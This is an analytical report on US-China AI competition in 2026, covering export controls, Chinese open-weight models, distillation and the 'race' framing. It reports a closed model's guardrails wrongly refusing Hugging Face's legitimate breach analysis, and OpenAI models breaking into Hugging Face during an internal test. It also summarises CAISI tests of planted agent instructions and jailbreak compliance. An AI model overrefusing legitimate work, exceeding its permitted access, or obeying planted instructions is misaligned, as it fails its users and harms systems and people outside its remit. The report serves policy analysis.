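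China makes few AI chips itself. *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by a retired Air Force officer, cites Lutnick's estimate that Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and contrasts this with the roughly one million reduced-performance Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024. These counts exaggerate the difference in raw computing power. Huawei's 910C has a computing score of around 12,000, about five times the H20's, so 200,000 of them would roughly match a million H20s. But the Nvidia chips would have about six times the combined memory speed, so they would be much more useful for answering users.

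Bessent had a point about individual chips, since Huawei's calculates faster than the H20. But equivalence is a weak argument for selling the H20 when Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, because each H20 would add to China's supply without replacing a Huawei chip.

### The argument over lost sales

Supporters of selling argue that refusing hands the Chinese market to Huawei. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, called the H200 decision right because American chipmakers can put the revenue into research and stay ahead. It objected only to the government's demand for a share. (Michael Brown, who signed the July letter, listed ITIF as his affiliation.) White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett warned that if China does not buy American chips, it will develop its own and might "jump ahead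 in the race for chips".

China did bring in about $17 billion, or 13%, of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025. But Sobolik (2026), in *We Should Starve Adversaries' AI Compute*, replied that the controls did not seem to be hurting the company materially, and quoted Huang's boast in February that demand for computing was "growing exponentially". As long as Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes elsewhere, a lost Chinese order costs it little research money, though the argument that the controls cut its research funding would be stronger in a slump.

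The second half of the case, that sales keep China dependent, has less support. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepts that the 2022 controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance, but doubts that renewed sales can reverse it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance and restricts foreign firms as domestic ones improve. Beijing's ban on the H20 fits this description. If China will buy American chips only until it can replace them, selling more doesn't prevent the outcome Hassett feared.

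Jaffer's condition about American competitiveness was reasonable, and the chip controls seem to have met it so far. No foreign supplier has replaced the restricted chips with comparable ones in similar numbers, and Huawei's gains have come mostly inside China.

His estimate of a two- or three-year delay is harder to check. *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular*, by thezvi, quotes McGuire as saying that China does not plan to make a chip better than the H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so Chinese chips would be at least three years behind. Some of that lag existed before October 2022, and Chinese companies can reduce its effect on their AI models by smuggling or renting the chips they cannot make.

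## Chinese open-weight models and the American lead in 2026

Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, yet in July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model overtook Anthropic's most advanced public model on a popular coding leaderboard. American companies were already building products on other Chinese models. That month Jaffer discussed these developments with Paul Saunders in the Center for the National Interest podcast *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race (w/ Jamil Jaffer)*. The written introduction lists their topics, including the consequences of losing the race and whether Washington can regulate a technology that changes so quickly, but it doesn't include Jaffer's answers. There is no known transcript, and no known article by Jaffer on the subject in *The National Interest*, where he is a contributing editor.

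They also discussed a break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a huge public collection of AI models. On 21 July, after the recording, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken in while running without their cyber safeguards for an internal test.

Jaffer's clearest known statement of the stakes predates these events. In *National Security Challenges*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Jaffer (2024) argued that whichever country dominates quantum computing, biotechnology and AI will probably win the wider geopolitical contest too. In his account, China took American technology through theft, forced joint ventures and purchases of bankrupt companies, manufactured it more cheaply than others could, and is now innovating on top of it. He put the state loans and subsidies behind this effort at well over a trillion dollars.

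In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) similarly compares China's free models to Huawei's telecoms business, arguing that China gives the models away, sells the products around them and profits from customers' dependence.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July, caused the alarm. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (writing the parts of a website or app that users see). No Chinese model had done that before. The podcast's introduction is therefore right that Chinese models have pulled ahead "by some measures", though this leaderboard covers only one skill.

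K3 is a little behind the best American models in broader comparisons. In September Sharma reported that independent measures placed it within one generation of them, which probably means several months at the current pace of releases. American developers have since released newer models. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third.

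The American lead is therefore real but short. This counts against the expectation that China's lack of compute would widen the gap, although rented chips and distillation may have helped Moonshot keep up.

### Why American companies use them

Hugging Face first asked an American closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) to analyse data from the break-in, according to *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* in Just Security, an online law and policy journal. The model refused because its guardrails wrongly flagged the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

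Hugging Face benefited because it could run the model itself, and the model's Chinese origin mattered much less. An equally good American open-weight model would also have worked, as would a closed model whose developer had given trusted defenders wider access. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) observed that what a model had done was more important news than that week's argument between Washington and Beijing over whose models others should use.

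Most companies use Chinese models for more ordinary reasons. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. ThePrint adds Cognition, an American startup that appears to have built a coding agent on a model from Z.ai, which seemed to confirm this in a public post. A company like Cognition can skip the most expensive stage of training and spend its money on adapting the model to its product.

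It is harder to say how common this is. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* cites a report that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, but this figure excludes developers who build on closed models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, but anyone can upload a derivative, and many may have few users. Some companies may not know which models they are using. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an industry analyst quoted on longform.social, said that a business is "often several layers removed from the original source" because the model arrives inside another company's software.

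The price advantage depends on how one measures it. Luong found that Chinese developers charge far less than foreign competitors for high-end products. But models need different amounts of text to finish the same job, so a model with a low price per word can still be expensive per task. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar results. Companies that download a model must also pay to run it. Just holding K3's parameters in memory would take 18 H100s, even at half a byte per parameter.

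### Censorship, insecure code and data

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. The DeepSeek models' responses contained four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which supports Jaffer's complaint about censorship.

DeepSeek's security results were worse. CAISI built agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents using American frontier models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI, but bias in choosing the tests would hardly explain differences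 that large. They probably come from weaker safety training rather than instructions from Beijing, and another developer could reduce them with further training. Hugging Face found that a lack of guardrails can also be useful.

The evidence for weakened code comes from CrowdStrike, the security company Jaffer cited in March. Its researchers gave DeepSeek's R1 programming tasks and varied the details about who wanted the code. They ran the downloadable version, so any effect had to come from the model and not from filters on DeepSeek's website. With no political details in the prompt, 19% of R1's code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. When the code was for Falun Gong, the clearest effect was that R1 refused to write it in about 45% of cases.

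The podcast's introduction mentions reports of "deliberately weakened code", but CrowdStrike did not find that DeepSeek had done this on purpose. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's line might have accidentally made it worse at related subjects. Jaffer inferred in March that there are subtler distortions nobody has noticed, and those could also be accidental. Few American businesses will mention Tibet in a prompt, so the 19% matters more to most of them than the increase, and they all need to check the code.

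On data security, War on the Rocks warned that users of Chinese models send proprietary code and business plans to systems that China's security services can access, because Chinese law requires companies to help with intelligence work. This is a serious objection to using a service hosted in China, but it does not apply to a company that runs the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, or rents it from an American host that does not share the data.

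### Distillation and how much it explains

To distill a rival's model, a developer asks it a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. The new model gains skills that the developer would otherwise have had to teach it through expensive trial and error. Distillation especially appeals to companies short of chips, so the export controls may have increased the incentive to do it. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House China committee in April that China's weakness in capital, talent and semiconductors increasingly forces it to compete by illegitimate means.

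American accusations that Chinese companies distill American models have grown broader. Just Security reported that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface. After R1 came out, White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 American developers said the practice was happening on an industrial scale. In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to make K3. Fedasiuk (2026) reported in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Treasury Secretary Bessent had threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that built their models on "theft". The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) that on 8 September three US security agencies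 accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

"Theft" and Jaffer's "stolen" are contestable descriptions of distillation. It is a standard technique and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A company that did so would have broken a contract, possibly using fake accounts, but would not have taken the model's parameters. On 27 July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation. OpenAI, one of the alleged victims, signed it days later. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* read the letter as rejecting the charge against Kimi, although the letter does not mention China.

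Officials and analysts also disagree about how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cited an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* doubted that distillation alone could account for K3. According to Sobolik's *America's NIMBY Problem*, even the White House's accusation was that distillation explained K3's ability "in part".

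The more modest estimates seem more likely. Moonshot still had to train a base model of 2.8 trillion parameters, which takes data, engineers and a great deal of compute. Copying answers also tends to produce a model somewhat worse than the original, so it does not easily explain how K3 beat Fable 5 at frontend coding. But it could have saved Moonshot months of work, which would be a large share of a gap of only several months. If American developers block the practice, the next few Chinese releases should show how much Chinese developers depended on it.

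### Restricting Chinese models or competing with them

In March, Jaffer warned that companies build on Chinese models "at their peril," which comes close to telling them to stay away. He has made no known proposal for how Congress or regulators should treat these models in particular. He was already warning against burdening American technology companies in 2022, when he co-wrote the op-ed *Kneecapping U.S. Tech Companies Is a Recipe for Economic Disaster*, according to a list of his publications at George Mason University.

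The House chairs' recommendations would turn a warning like his into policy by keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairs fear that removing the models later would take years. The administration has considered banning some of them outright. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire explained that the administration objects to the models' Chinese origin, not their openness, and noted that Washington has already banned Chinese cars and routers on security grounds. Models are harder to ban than routers because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A ban would also bind American companies while their foreign competitors kept the cheaper option. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* therefore recommends gathering evidence about each model before restricting it. New evidence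 would help because existing research mostly covers DeepSeek's 2025 models and may not hold for K3 or GLM 5.2.

Others would rather give companies better models to use. In *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, Hsu wants America and its allies to release open-weight models at scale and on a dependable schedule, so that anyone building on one knows a successor is coming. The Wire China cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such curbs, American companies could keep the versions they had already downloaded, but those would soon be out of date, making a dependable supply of American and allied models more valuable.

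The proposal fits Jaffer's preference for innovation over regulation, and it addresses the practical reasons companies give for choosing Chinese models. It fits less well with his concern about theft, because Chinese developers could download an American open-weight model instead of distilling it. It would also require American companies to give away what they now sell. These companies' advice tends to follow their business interests. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) quotes an OpenAI executive's warning of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, while the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to users of models from any country, called the Chinese ones "excellent". Government policy is still unsettled. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, Commerce Secretary Lutnick may encourage American open releases, and the administration's new framework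 for checking models before release covers only closed ones.

### Whether the contest is a race

A deeper objection is that "second place" assumes a single race with a finish line. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. They are responding to a White House that removed safety reporting requirements and titled its AI plan "Winning the Race". Technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called the belief that China will win if America slows down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

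Two different arguments support this view. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to keep a durable lead, so a brief lead is not worth giving up safety rules for. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, published by Just Security in October 2026, argues that Americans overestimate what China can do, as they overestimated the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s. K3 is better evidence for the first argument, which depends on the gap being small and easily closed, than for the second, which depends on China being too weak to close it.

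China may also have a different goal. Chan, who testified at the same April hearing as Mahmood, said the United States would have a decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability in all areas) mattered, but he thinks China is taking a different approach. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this partly to the constraints on Chinese developers and partly to Beijing's policy. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* found that these developers concentrate on efficient models that customers can adapt to many uses. The United States could stay ahead in frontier AI while most of the world's developers build on Chinese models.

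This possibility is missing from Jaffer's 2024 claim that the country that dominates these technologies will probably win the larger contest. The claim also assumes that a technological lead lasts long enough to become political power, which is doubtful when rivals catch up within months and publish their models. His case is stronger in cybersecurity. OpenAI's models broke into a real company during a test. A government that has such a model a few months before its rivals can use that time to find and fix its own weaknesses or to exploit theirs.
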